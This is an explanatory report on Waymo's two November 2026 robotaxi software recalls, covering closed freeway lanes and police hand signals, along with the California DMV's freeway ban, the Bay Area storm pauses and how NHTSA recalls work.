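# Waymo's November 2026 software recalls and San Francisco service pauses

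## What happened in November 2026, and how a robotaxi recall works

Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs a robotaxi service in several US cities, carrying paying passengers with no human driver on board. On Thursday 19 November 2026 it filed two safety recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that oversees vehicle defects, and it announced them on Friday. One recall concerns cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving there. The other concerns cars that mishandled manual traffic control at intersections, where a police officer or other authorised person directs traffic by hand. The dates come from a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in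 *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Both recalls cover the same cars, apparently the whole fleet.

In the same weeks, Waymo twice stopped carrying passengers in San Francisco and the wider Bay Area, on 18 November and again from 23 November, because of flooding and storms, not the recalls. A software recall does not require the cars to leave the road, and Hogan notes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that these taxis stay in service while Waymo changes their software. The closed-lane recall keeps them off freeways for now but does not affect their use on city streets.

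Press coverage made the events easy to confuse. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) mentioned California's ban on freeway driving in the opening lines of a story about rain. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, discussed both recalls alongside the same ban. That makes sense for the recall over closed lanes, but much less for the officer-signal recall, because Waymo finished installing that fix on 6 November, five days before the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted its permits.

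The exact times of the storm pauses come from The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in an online incident register, and Leib's (2026) *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*. Barmann (2026) adds in *Monday Morning Headlines* that the later pause had no end date.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo cars have eight closed-lane incidents | Rivers |
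| 6 November | Waymo completes the software update for officers' signals | Claims Journal |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents | Rivers |
| 11 November | The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways | Claims Journal ("last week") |
| Same week | NHTSA announces an inquiry into Waymo's earlier school-bus recall | Claims Journal |
| 18 November, about 11 a.m. | Waymo pauses Bay Area rides because of flooding | The Machine Record |
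| 18 November | Waymo stops freeway driving across the United States | Hogan |
| 19 November | Waymo files both recalls | Claims Journal |
| 20 November | Waymo announces both recalls | Claims Journal |
| 22 November | Waymo and San Francisco's mayor announce another pause | Leib |
| 23 November, 4 a.m. | That pause begins | Leib |
| 30 November | The closed-lane recall still has no final fix | Rivers |

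Sources disagree about when the California bar took effect. Focal News, a small local outlet, reported on 18 November that it took effect on the 17th. Reuters reported on Friday 20 November that it took effect "last week", which fits 11 November but not the 17th.

### The company and its cars

Regulators use the term automated driving system (ADS) for the hardware and software that does all the driving. Waymo's fleet uses two versions, the 5th generation on the electric Jaguar I-PACE and the 6th on newer vehicles such as the Ojai, an electric van. When a car encounters a situation it cannot resolve, it can send a question to a remote employee, who can give it information or suggest a path, but the ADS still does the driving.

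Waymo also sets, within its permits, the roads and weather in which the ADS may drive. Narrowing this scope of operation is Waymo's fastest remedy, because it can stop every car from driving on freeways or in heavy rain before working out how the software should handle them.

Parks reports in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* that Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 and planned to operate in more than 20 cities during 2026. Waymo suspended freeway rides on 19 May 2026, after its cars drove into construction zones. The suspension lasted at least several weeks, and the cars were back on freeways by October. Waymo took them off freeways again on 18 November, about a year after the service began.

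The recalls give a rough measure of the fleet, since each one covers every driverless-capable car with the affected ADS. A recall in May 2025 covered 1,212 vehicles, and the November 2026 recalls cover 4,488, which is 3.7 times as many. The counts are not strictly comparable, however. A recall in May 2026 that included both ADS generations covered 3,791 vehicles, while one in June that included only the 5th generation covered 3,871. Waymo may have added cars in between or counted at different cut-off dates. Because all cars with a given version of the software share its faults, a mistake by a handful of them can lead to a recall of thousands. The size of these recalls therefore reflects the size of the fleet, not the severity of the defect.

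### From incident to remedy

A software recall is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect that the manufacturer fixes by changing software. In Waymo's case, the recalled product is legally the automated driving system (ADS), not the car. NHTSA therefore files these recalls under equipment, which is why their numbers contain an E, as in 26E086, the November closed-lane recall.

Waymo's June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones, number 26E035, shows the usual order of events.

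1. Cars make a mistake on the road. One Waymo car on 11 April, and five more on 19 April, drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and into freeway construction zones.
2. The company reviews it. Waymo's Field Safety Committee, the internal body that responds to incidents, began a series of meetings on 20 April, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. It restricted freeway driving in Phoenix while engineers worked on a fix. On 18 May seven cars drove into lanes under construction in the Bay Area, and the next day Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere.
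3. The company decides. American Bazaar (2026) gives 8 June as the day on which the Safety Board, the internal body that rules on recalls, chose to issue one.
4. The company notifies the government. It does this in a Part 573 report, named after the part of the federal regulations that requires it. The report states what the defect is, how many vehicles may have it, how the company found it and how it will fix it. A manufacturer has five working days from its decision to file. Waymo reported on 12 June, four days after the board's decision.
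5. NHTSA acknowledges the notice. Its letter of 17 June, NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), assigned the recall number, repeated Waymo's description of the defect and listed the company's duties. It is not a certificate that the fix works. NHTSA asked Waymo only to check that the details matched its own records.
6. The company installs the remedy. A republished NHTSA record, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, dates the start of the software update to 16 June.

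These steps can overlap. NHTSA's letter of 17 June described the remedy as still under development, although Waymo had begun installing it the day before. Manufacturers also revise their reports during a recall. On 2 July, Waymo submitted another version of its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which describes the defect in the same way as the 17 June version.

Until a permanent fix is ready, a company will often use an interim remedy, a temporary measure that limits the danger. Waymo has done this by restricting where and in what conditions its cars drive. Before it recalled its cars in May 2026 for driving onto flooded roads, it had already tightened their weather limits and updated their maps. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), every affected car had those changes by 20 April, eleven days before Waymo reported the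 defect. In the November closed-lane recall, Waymo is likewise keeping its cars off freeways until a software fix is ready.

Sometimes NHTSA opens an investigation before a company decides on a recall. On 13 May 2024 it opened a preliminary evaluation, an early form of defect investigation, into Waymo cars that had hit gates, chains and similar objects. Ten days later it sent the company a request for information that cited seven such collisions. Waymo wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that it had already identified the problem and was working on software updates when the evaluation began. It later gave NHTSA details of nine more collisions, the last on 11 December 2024, and discussed with the agency how to compare the risk of automated cars with that of other traffic. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 1 May 2025, nearly a year after the evaluation opened.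 Nobody was hurt in any of the collisions.

### What "voluntary" means

Waymo called the November recalls voluntary, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The word is accurate in the narrow sense that the company acted before NHTSA ordered it to. But NHTSA has the power to order a recall, and a manufacturer must report a safety defect once it concludes that its product has one, though it has some choice about when it reaches that conclusion.

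The rest of the recall process is mostly paperwork and lasts for years. In its letters on the May and June recalls, NHTSA reminded Waymo that it must file eight consecutive quarterly reports and then three annual ones, which amounts to about five years of reporting on each recall. Waymo must also send the agency a copy of any notice or bulletin about the recall within five days of issuing it. If a manufacturer files its recall report without a final remedy, NHTSA can require it to provide one later. The agency did so for the flooded-road recall, marking its letter to Waymo "AMENDED 573 REQUIRED". The November closed-lane recall also began without a final remedy, so Waymo will presumably have to amend that report too.

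In an ordinary recall, the carmaker has to write to everyone who bought the car, and many owners never get the repair done. Waymo avoids this problem because it owns every affected car and can see which software each one has. In its 2025 report on chains and gates, it gave its ownership of the cars as the reason it had no owners or dealers to notify. But even after every car has received an update, the fleet can still have the defect. NHTSA uses an investigation called a recall query to check whether an earlier recall fixed the problem, and it has now opened one about Waymo's cars and stopped school buses.

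Ownership also helps to explain why Waymo sometimes files a recall for a defect it has already dealt with. It finished updating its cars for chains and gates on 26 December 2024 and decided on the recall more than four months later, which it said was "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". The school-bus recall came about a month after the software release meant to fix the problem, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) described all the affected cars as already updated. The officer-signal recall came 13 days after its update.

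Such a filing changes nothing for the cars on the road that day, but the company must still report the defect because it existed while the cars were carrying people. A later update does not cancel that duty. The filing also puts the defect and the claimed fix on the public record. If Waymo had updated its software for school buses without filing a recall, NHTSA would have had no recall remedy to hold the company to when the violations continued.

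### Who can stop a robotaxi in California

Several authorities oversee robotaxis, and their powers differ. NHTSA can investigate safety defects and order recalls nationwide, but it does not license a robotaxi service before it starts. The California DMV issues the permits that allow driverless cars on the state's public roads, and it can restrict or suspend them, as it did on 11 November. Its authority ends at the state line, and Waymo itself decided to halt freeway driving elsewhere in the country. To run a driverless taxi business in California, a company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger transport. Cities have very little formal power because they issue no permits for driverless cars, so in practice they rely on requests. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that Waymo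 had agreed to the 23 November pause, and the mayor, Daniel Lurie, thanked the company for its decision. Waymo said that it was acting "proactively" while the city was asking people to avoid nonessential travel. The National Transportation Safety Board, another federal body, investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but it cannot take a car off the road.

### Eight recalls since February 2024

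News reports disagree about how many recalls Waymo has had. In June 2026, WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) called the construction-zone recall the company's fourth in 28 months. Parks called it the sixth and named the defects behind the other five. NHTSA's numbers show four Waymo recalls in the 13 months from May 2025 to June 2026, and the two from 2024 on Parks's list make six. WFTV's 28 months go back to the earliest recall, in February 2024, so its count is two short. The November filings bring the total to eight.

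The vehicle count for the school-bus recall comes from *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus*, another republished NHTSA record. Parks lists the 2024 recalls only by defect.

| NHTSA number | Reported | Defect | Vehicles | State of the fix at filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | February 2024 | Errors around vehicles under tow | – | – |
| – | June 2024 | Low-speed collision with utility pole | – | – |
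| 25E-034 | 12 May 2025 | Collisions with chains and gates | 1,212 | Installed |
| 25E084 | 8 December 2025 | Drove past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Installed |
| 26E026 | 1 May 2026 | Slowed but entered flooded lanes | 3,791 | Interim only |
| 26E035 | 12 June 2026 | Drove through freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Interim only |
| 26E086 | 19 November 2026 | Entered and followed closed lanes | 4,488 | Interim only |
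| – | 19 November 2026 | Mishandled police directions at intersections | 4,488 | Installed |

Four of the eight recalls came in 2026, a faster pace than before. But the fleet was growing and had begun to drive on freeways, so the count alone cannot show whether the software was getting worse. Two of the 2026 recalls concern freeways, where Waymo did not carry members of the public until late 2025.

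The November figure is also in some dispute. The Machine Record notes that one press report gave 3,871 vehicles for the new recalls, and its list of sources points to the news site IJR. The June recall covered exactly that number, but it applied only to the 5th-generation ADS. The November recalls cover the 5th and 6th generations together, so an identical total would be a coincidence. Most likely the report reused the June figure by mistake, and 4,488 is the better number. Hogan also described closed lanes and hand signals as parts of "the same recall", but they are separate filings, and by the end of November Waymo had installed a fix for only one of them.

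## Robotaxis in closed freeway lanes: one recall, a fix, and a second recall

In November 2026, Waymo issued its second recall in just over five months for cars driving in parts of a freeway that road crews had closed. After the first recall, in June, the company installed new software on every affected car and returned the fleet to freeways, but by autumn its cars were entering closed lanes again.

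### Thirteen incidents in the spring

The spring incidents began when Phoenix cars drove past ramp-closure signs, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. In its report to NHTSA, Waymo called the construction zones they entered "pre-planned", so a car with the closure schedule could have chosen another route before it reached the signs.

After the Field Safety Committee's first meeting on 20 April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman, an engineer who writes about the safety of self-driving cars, argues that this was too slow. He thinks a company with safety as its top priority would have begun investigating on 11 April and taken its cars out of service without waiting for more cases. The filing records no action in the nine days before the meeting, but Koopman acknowledges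 that someone at Waymo may already have been looking into the first incident.

On 18 May a different kind of failure occurred in another region, the San Francisco Bay Area. Seven cars driving on an open freeway passed between cones into a lane closed for construction and kept driving in it. A list of closed ramps would have been little help, because the freeway was open and the cars' route was valid. That may be why the April measures did not prevent the May incidents.

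Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". A video made one of the seven rides widely known. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), that car accelerated to dangerous speeds through the work zone with a couple on board while police chased it.

Waymo suspended freeway driving on 19 May. Its Safety Board reviewed the matter on 1 June and asked for more information about how the cars performed around construction before deciding on the recall. None of the thirteen incidents caused a collision or injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

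Twelve of the thirteen incidents happened on two days. Because the cars share software, a layout of signs and cones that misleads one car will probably mislead the next. The total therefore depends partly on how many Waymo cars reached a closure before somebody stepped in, and the thirteen incidents may have happened at only a few sites. The first incident at a site is a useful warning if the company can act on it within minutes.

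### Two causes

Waymo told NHTSA that the causes behind recall 26E035 were "failing to recognize the construction zone" and/or "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". It did not say how many incidents each cause explained, but it named both for the Bay Area and only the failure to recognise the construction zone for Phoenix.

Software can detect every cone in a work zone as a solid object and steer around each one without recognising that together they close a lane. Recognising the closure depends on how the cones are arranged and on other clues, such as a warning sign half a mile back or a truck with a flashing arrow.

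The second cause can send a car into a work zone that it has recognised. Suppose a robotaxi is driving at 55 miles an hour in the second lane from the right, and a crew has closed the right-hand lane with a row of cones. Traffic ahead is slowing to merge, and a truck on the left begins to move into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi can brake hard with another vehicle close behind it, or it can move right, through wide gaps between the cones, into a long stretch of empty road. If the software plans only a few seconds ahead and uses only what its sensors detect, the closed lane looks like the safest place to go.

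Driving software commonly handles such choices by comparing several possible paths, giving each a cost and taking the cheapest. Waymo's filing does not describe its cars' calculations, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate the method:

- A collision costs 1,000 points.
- Braking in lane carries a 2% chance of a rear-end collision, so it costs 20 points.
- Moving between the cones carries an apparent 0.1% chance of a collision, which costs 1 point, plus a fixed penalty for entering a closed lane.

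With a penalty of 5 points, the closed lane has a total score of 6 and the car drives through the cones. Raising the penalty to 100 brings the total to 101, and the car stays in its current lane and brakes, although it detects the same cones.

The penalty for crossing a line of cones also has to account for dangers the sensors cannot yet detect, such as a worker about to step out from behind a parked truck or a trench at the end of the lane, around the next bend. But if engineers made the penalty too large, the car would not cross the cones even when a worker was waving traffic through or when crossing was the only way to avoid a serious crash.

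Koopman suggests a more ordinary scenario, in which a car uses the closed part of the road to get around backed-up traffic, with no truck needed to force it over. Slade's memory of trouble near a merge fits both scenarios, though a passenger cannot tell what the software was responding to.

Koopman also asks whether the problem is a side effect of end-to-end machine learning, in which one trained network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Engineers may have no separate penalty to raise in such a system, so they would have to retrain the network on better examples and then check that its driving had not become worse elsewhere. The question cannot be answered from the filings.

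### Why work zones are difficult

A robotaxi normally uses both a detailed stored map and its sensors' view of the road. A road crew can make the map wrong in an hour, and the ADS then has to follow the cones instead of a map that is almost always right. Knutsson's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* attributes the difficulty to quick changes in lanes, cones and signs.

Making the software quicker to treat cones as a lane closure also makes false alarms more likely. Crews stack cones on the shoulder before a job and sometimes leave signs standing afterward. A car that treated each of these as a closure would brake or swerve unnecessarily on a fast road, and the driver behind would not expect it. Waymo has to limit both missed closures and false alarms, and a change that reduces one can easily increase the other.

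Cones marking a closed lane fall over, gaps in the line grow, and contractors lay them out differently. Human drivers compensate by using other clues, such as work lights, parked machinery and the behaviour of the cars in front. An ADS can use the same clues if it has been trained to interpret them, but traffic often hides them. In a dense queue, the vehicle ahead may also block the view of every cone except the nearest.

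Speed makes all of this harder. A car's braking distance equals the square of its speed divided by twice its rate of braking. With firm braking of 3 metres per second squared, a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour and about 141 metres from 65. At 65, it also travels 29 metres for every second the software takes to decide. A late decision that would be harmless on a city street can put the car well inside a freeway work zone.

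Waymo's cars have also had limited practice with freeway closures. Waymo had offered freeway rides to the public for only about five months when the Phoenix incidents began, and closures make up a small part of most freeway trips. Engineers can simulate more examples, but simulations include only the kinds of layout that someone thought to add.

Once a car is inside a closed lane, no option is entirely safe. It can stop where trucks and workers are moving, cross the cones again into fast traffic, or keep driving. In an empty lane, little would prompt the software to stop or leave.

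### The June remedy

The version of the June recall report dated 17 June contained little more than a promise. Waymo wrote that it would make software improvements so that cars avoided construction zones and could tell when they were inside one, and that it would add "operational protocols". The amended version of 2 July described the finished remedy, which had six parts:

1. Better recognition of freeway construction zones. This addressed the first cause directly.
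2. A change in priorities, so that the software ranked construction zones more appropriately against other freeway hazards. In the example above, this would mean raising the penalty for the closed lane.
3. Lower speed whenever a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. The car does not have to be certain, so it can slow down while it is still working out where it is.
4. A better response to authorised emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Waymo did not link this to the May police chase, but it matches what reportedly went wrong there.
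5. Operational changes to identify planned closures and keep cars from entering them. Phoenix had shown the need for this.
6. More scope for remote assistance after a car has entered a construction zone.

Only the first two measures and the fifth help keep a car out of a work zone. The other three limit the harm once it has entered, and two of those start only when the car detects that it may be in one. If the car doesn't recognize the work zone at all, it won't slow down or change how it responds to police. Advance information about closures doesn't depend on recognition in the same way, but it covers only work that was planned, recorded correctly and carried out on schedule.

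Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, nine days after it started installing the software. Every car capable of driverless operation had the update by 29 June, so freeway driving resumed up to four days before the installation was complete. Waymo did not say whether it returned only cars that already had the update.

Waymo estimated that all of the recalled cars had the defect. It said it left out its other cars because they were not capable of driverless freeway driving.

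In June, before the July amendment, Koopman asked why anyone should believe that Waymo's next quick fix would work. The finished remedy was more than a quick fix, since it changed how the cars perceived work zones and how they chose between dangers. But Waymo started the update less than a month after halting freeway driving, and the new software could still fail in a kind of work zone that the company did not test in those weeks.

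### Eleven more incidents

After eight closed-lane incidents starting on 1 October, Waymo updated the software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing Wilkins quotes. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that a crew had coned off for construction. As in the spring, the company reported no collisions or injuries, according to Rivers.

The word "exposure" suggests that the update was meant more to reduce how many closures the cars encountered than to improve how they interpreted them. Waymo finished installing its separate fix for police hand signals on the same day, so both changes may have arrived in one software release. Three incidents within three days showed that the closure update was not enough.

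About three months passed between the end of the June installation and the first of the autumn incidents. The remedy may have worked during that time, but the published figures do not establish that there were no incidents in July, August or September. They may start on 1 October because that is a natural date from which a company would review its recent records.

Waymo recorded 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The November recall covered 16% more vehicles than the June one, so the number of incidents per car was somewhat lower in the autumn. This is weak evidence of whether the remedy reduced the danger, because Waymo has not said how many closures its cars passed in either period. The remedy could have halved the risk per closure or done almost nothing, and the totals could still have looked like these. Restrictions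 on freeway driving after 20 April also make the spring a poor baseline.

By then, Waymo was using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Aguilar Prieto's report appeared on the evening of 17 November, so the national halt to freeway driving must have come at least a day before 18 November, the date Hogan gives.

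### The Burlingame closure

In the best-known of the autumn incidents, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of US Route 101 that was closed for active construction near Burlingame, just south of San Francisco's airport. The California DMV told KQED that this was one reason for its order barring Waymo's driverless cars from freeways (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Another was that a Waymo car appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. Rivers places the traffic break one day after the work-zone incident.

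The Machine Record says that the three cars entered "on separate occasions". If so, each car made the same mistake independently rather than following another through a gap. This would match the pattern of the spring, when several cars failed one after another on the same day.

It is not clear how these three cars fit into Waymo's count. Two dates are plausible:

- Monday 9 November. The recall filing also has three cars in coned-off lanes on that day. KQED wrote on Tuesday 17 November that the Burlingame incident had happened "last week", which fits the 9th. The traffic break would then have fallen on the 10th, one day before the DMV's order took effect.
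- Thursday 5 November. This would fit if the DMV's "last week" dated from about the time when it drew up the order. The Burlingame cars would then be three of the first eight in Waymo's count, and the three on 9 November would be a different group.

The matching number is only weak evidence that the two groups are the same, since small clusters are common in these incidents. The date matters because of the software update on 6 November. If the cars entered the closure on the 5th, they were running the old software, so the DMV's example isn't evidence of whether the update worked. If they entered on the 9th, the update had already failed to keep cars out when the DMV acted. Either way, the DMV's three cars appear to be among Waymo's total of eleven, and adding them to it would count them twice.

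### Recall 26E086

Waymo filed the second recall on 19 November. If it met the deadline of five working days for reporting a defect, it made its decision no earlier than 12 November. That was after the DMV's order and at least three days after the last three incidents. Waymo had responded to the first eight incidents with a software update, and it filed the recall only after the update proved insufficient.

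According to The Machine Record, Waymo said the defect may, in unusual circumstances, cause a vehicle to inadvertently enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it. "Unusual" is fair for a single trip, but the whole fleet had eight incidents in 37 days, more than one a week, and lane closures for roadworks are an ordinary part of freeway driving.

Keeping the recalled cars off freeways, the interim remedy, removes the danger completely while it lasts. It also suspends a service Waymo had spent a year building up, so the company has good reason to want a permanent fix soon. In a statement quoted by Wilkins, a Waymo spokesperson called the two November recalls "standard steps" in validating and refining the technology as the company expands into "more complex driving environments".

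### Did the same defect return?

The two recalls concern very similar behaviour. NHTSA (2026) summarised the June defect as software that might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue driving. Waymo described the November defect in almost the same way, but with "lane" in place of "construction zone".

| | June recall, 26E035 | November recall, 26E086 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the cars went | Freeway construction zones | Closed freeway lanes |
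| Stated failure | Not recognising the zone, or giving other hazards priority | "Improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes |
| ADS | 5th generation | 5th and 6th generations |
| Vehicles | 3,871 | 4,488 |
| Incidents | 13 | 11 |
| Interim remedy | No freeway driving | No freeway driving |
| Final remedy | Installed by 29 June | Still in development on 30 November |

Wilkins attributes the November phrase about "improperly recognizing" closed lanes to the California DMV, but the accompanying link leads to the recall document on NHTSA's website, so the words are probably Waymo's. They clearly overlap with the first of the June causes. "Failing to avoid" could refer to the second cause, in which a car recognises a closure and enters it anyway, or it could simply describe what happens when recognition fails. The quoted wording omits other hazards taking priority, perhaps because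 the June update solved that part of the problem or because Waymo chose a shorter description.

Waymo's descriptions also differ on speed. In June it wrote that cars might "drive at speed" in construction zones, while in November it wrote only that they continue to drive. The June remedy was supposed to slow cars when they detected a possible work zone, so the change in wording may mean it had some success, though one missing phrase is weak evidence of that.

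"Closed freeway lane" is also the broader term, since police may close a lane after a crash with no construction nearby. The known incidents do not show that Waymo needed the broader term. The three cars on 9 November entered lanes closed for construction, and Waymo told KTVU (*Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026) that its freeway halt followed "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101. The DMV also treated the autumn incidents as a continuation of those in May. Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, described "recurring incursions" that came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

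The most important unknown is which generation of ADS the eleven cars had. The June recall left out the 6th generation. If most of the cars were 6th-generation, the main problem may have been carrying the June fix over to newer hardware with different sensors. If most were 5th-generation, cars that had received the full remedy still did what it was meant to prevent. A later software release may also have weakened a remedy that worked at first.

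The evidence so far shows that the hazard returned, but not whether the same software fault caused it. Knowing the generation and software release of each of the eleven cars would help greatly in answering that. It would also help to know whether each car had recognized that the lane was closed before entering it, because the remedy would be better recognition if it had not, and a change to the software's driving priorities if it had.

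## California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways

The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026, citing two events on consecutive days. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the department dated the Burlingame closure to Thursday 5 November and the traffic break on Interstate 280 to Friday 6 November.

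The Burlingame date means those three cars were probably running the software from before Waymo's 6 November update. They were separate from the three cars on 9 November, which the DMV left out of its public explanation.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

The California Highway Patrol (CHP), which polices the state's freeways, began a traffic break to clear debris from northbound I-280 near John Daly Boulevard, close to San Francisco's southern boundary. According to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the robotaxi approached the traffic that the patrol cars were holding back, edged toward an opening near them and hesitated. A patrol car swerved into the gap, and the robotaxi moved back into its lane behind the police with the other traffic.

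The CHP told NBC Bay Area that several officers had used their cars to block the robotaxi. The agency had not been in contact with Waymo before or after the incident.

Accounts of the robotaxi's speed differ. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, describes it speeding past traffic, coming dangerously close to a patrol car and switching on its turn signal. Potter describes the car edging forward and hesitating, which sounds much slower. Both could describe the same clip if the car arrived fast in a clear lane and slowed near the police.

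A traffic break is an unusual problem for driving software because it has no cones or signs, and usually no officer standing in the road. The patrol cars weave from lane to lane, often leaving a lane open beside them. If the software treats them as two slow vehicles with erratic drivers, it would normally signal and pass when a lane is clear, which is roughly what this car did. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, wonders whether Waymo's cars recognise police only when their lights are flashing. Even if the software recognises a police car, it also has to interpret the weaving as an order to stay behind, because drivers may pass a police car that is simply travelling slowly.

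Neither November recall clearly covers this mistake.

Someone at the front of the stopped traffic filmed the encounter. ABC7, a local television station, posted the video on Tuesday 10 November, and by 17 November it had more than 3.3 million views. Maxwell took the posting date for the date of the event, and Barmann placed it "early last week".

The DMV issued its order the day after ABC7 posted the video. The department's spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED only that the traffic break had contributed to the order, and the formal finding concerns construction zones. The video may have hurried the decision, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

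### What the order covers

The DMV placed the restriction on two of Waymo's permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). One is the deployment permit, which lets Waymo offer driverless rides to the public, and the other lets it test cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo therefore cannot run driverless tests on freeways either.

Waymo can still offer driverless rides on surface streets. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the company also plans to keep testing on freeways with a "trained autonomous specialist" in the car. The specialist sits behind the wheel and can take over.

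The order took effect the day the DMV issued it, but the department did not announce it until six days later, on Tuesday 17 November. This is probably why Focal News gave the 17th as the starting date.

The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". Groveman said this was because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones containing workers, vehicles and equipment.

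### The DMV's powers

The power to impose a restriction like this is new and comes from revised rules for autonomous vehicles that California adopted in April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists "targeted operational restrictions" among the enforcement tools the rules created. When public safety requires it, the department can limit a company's fleet size, how fast its cars drive, in what weather, and where, which includes barring them from freeways.

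The DMV can also revoke a permit altogether. The law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) lists the grounds, which include a finding that a company's testing or deployment poses an "imminent hazard". The department therefore described Waymo's freeway driving in words that could have supported revocation, but chose a much milder measure. Covington notes that the rules do not define a related term, "unreasonable risk", which leaves the department considerable discretion.

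Under California's earlier rules, a company could demand a hearing if the DMV suspended its permit. In its statement on 17 November, Waymo did not mention challenging the restriction. It said it was working "diligently and responsibly" with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway driving. Cooperation is probably quicker than a challenge, since a company that won a hearing would still need to fix its cars.

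Since 1 July 2026, the new rules have also let police send the manufacturer a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" when a robotaxi commits a traffic violation, because there is no driver to ticket. According to Maxwell, the company must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer considers the car's behaviour dangerous and asks for a priority review. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the DMV then investigates and decides what the company must correct. If the company cannot correct it, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

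Potter found no report of a citation for the I-280 incident. The DMV still restricted Waymo's permits five days later, so it evidently does not need a police notice to act.

Two other provisions let officials intervene during an emergency. Companies must staff a telephone line that connects first responders to a remote operator within 30 seconds, and they must clear their cars from an area within two minutes of an official order. Those times may be adequate for a house fire, but a car at 65 miles an hour travels about half a mile in 30 seconds and more than two miles in two minutes. The officers on I-280 had to close a gap immediately, so a phone call would not have helped them.

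### What Waymo has to prove

The restriction has no end date. MyNewsLA reports that Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their scope of operation before driverless freeway service can resume. The DMV will review the corrective measures and keep the restriction if it finds remaining deficiencies or if new information shows that the hazard persists.

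These conditions cover more than the closed-lane recall, 26E086. Waymo could finish that remedy and install it on every car without showing that the cars respond properly to a traffic break. The federal process also does not bind the DMV. NHTSA did not have to approve the June remedy before Waymo sent its cars back to freeways, but the state must now agree before they return to freeways in California.

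The DMV has not published a numerical standard, and a demanding one would take a lot of driving to meet. If it wanted 95% confidence that Waymo's cars would wrongly enter fewer than one closure in a thousand, the cars would need to handle about 3,000 closures in a row without a mistake. If *p* is the chance of an error at each closure, the chance of passing *n* closures without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 closures when *p* is 0.001. The closures would also have to be varied enough to represent the ones the cars will meet later.

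Testing with a specialist at the wheel can supply some of this evidence, but a careful specialist will take over before the car reaches the cones, and then nobody knows whether the car would have stayed out. Engineers can replay the moment in simulation to estimate what the car would have done. The DMV would have to decide how far to trust those estimates.

The restriction appears to remain in force in early December 2026. Neither Waymo nor the DMV has announced its end.

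### Waymo's response

Waymo's statement emphasised that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. That description looked weak within days, when Waymo's recall filing listed eleven closed-lane incidents in less than six weeks, all involving the same kind of mistake.

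Waymo went further than the order required and stopped driverless freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets, to "evaluate our performance". The decision makes sense because the cars share software. Defending freeway rides in Arizona would also have been awkward while California was calling them an imminent hazard.

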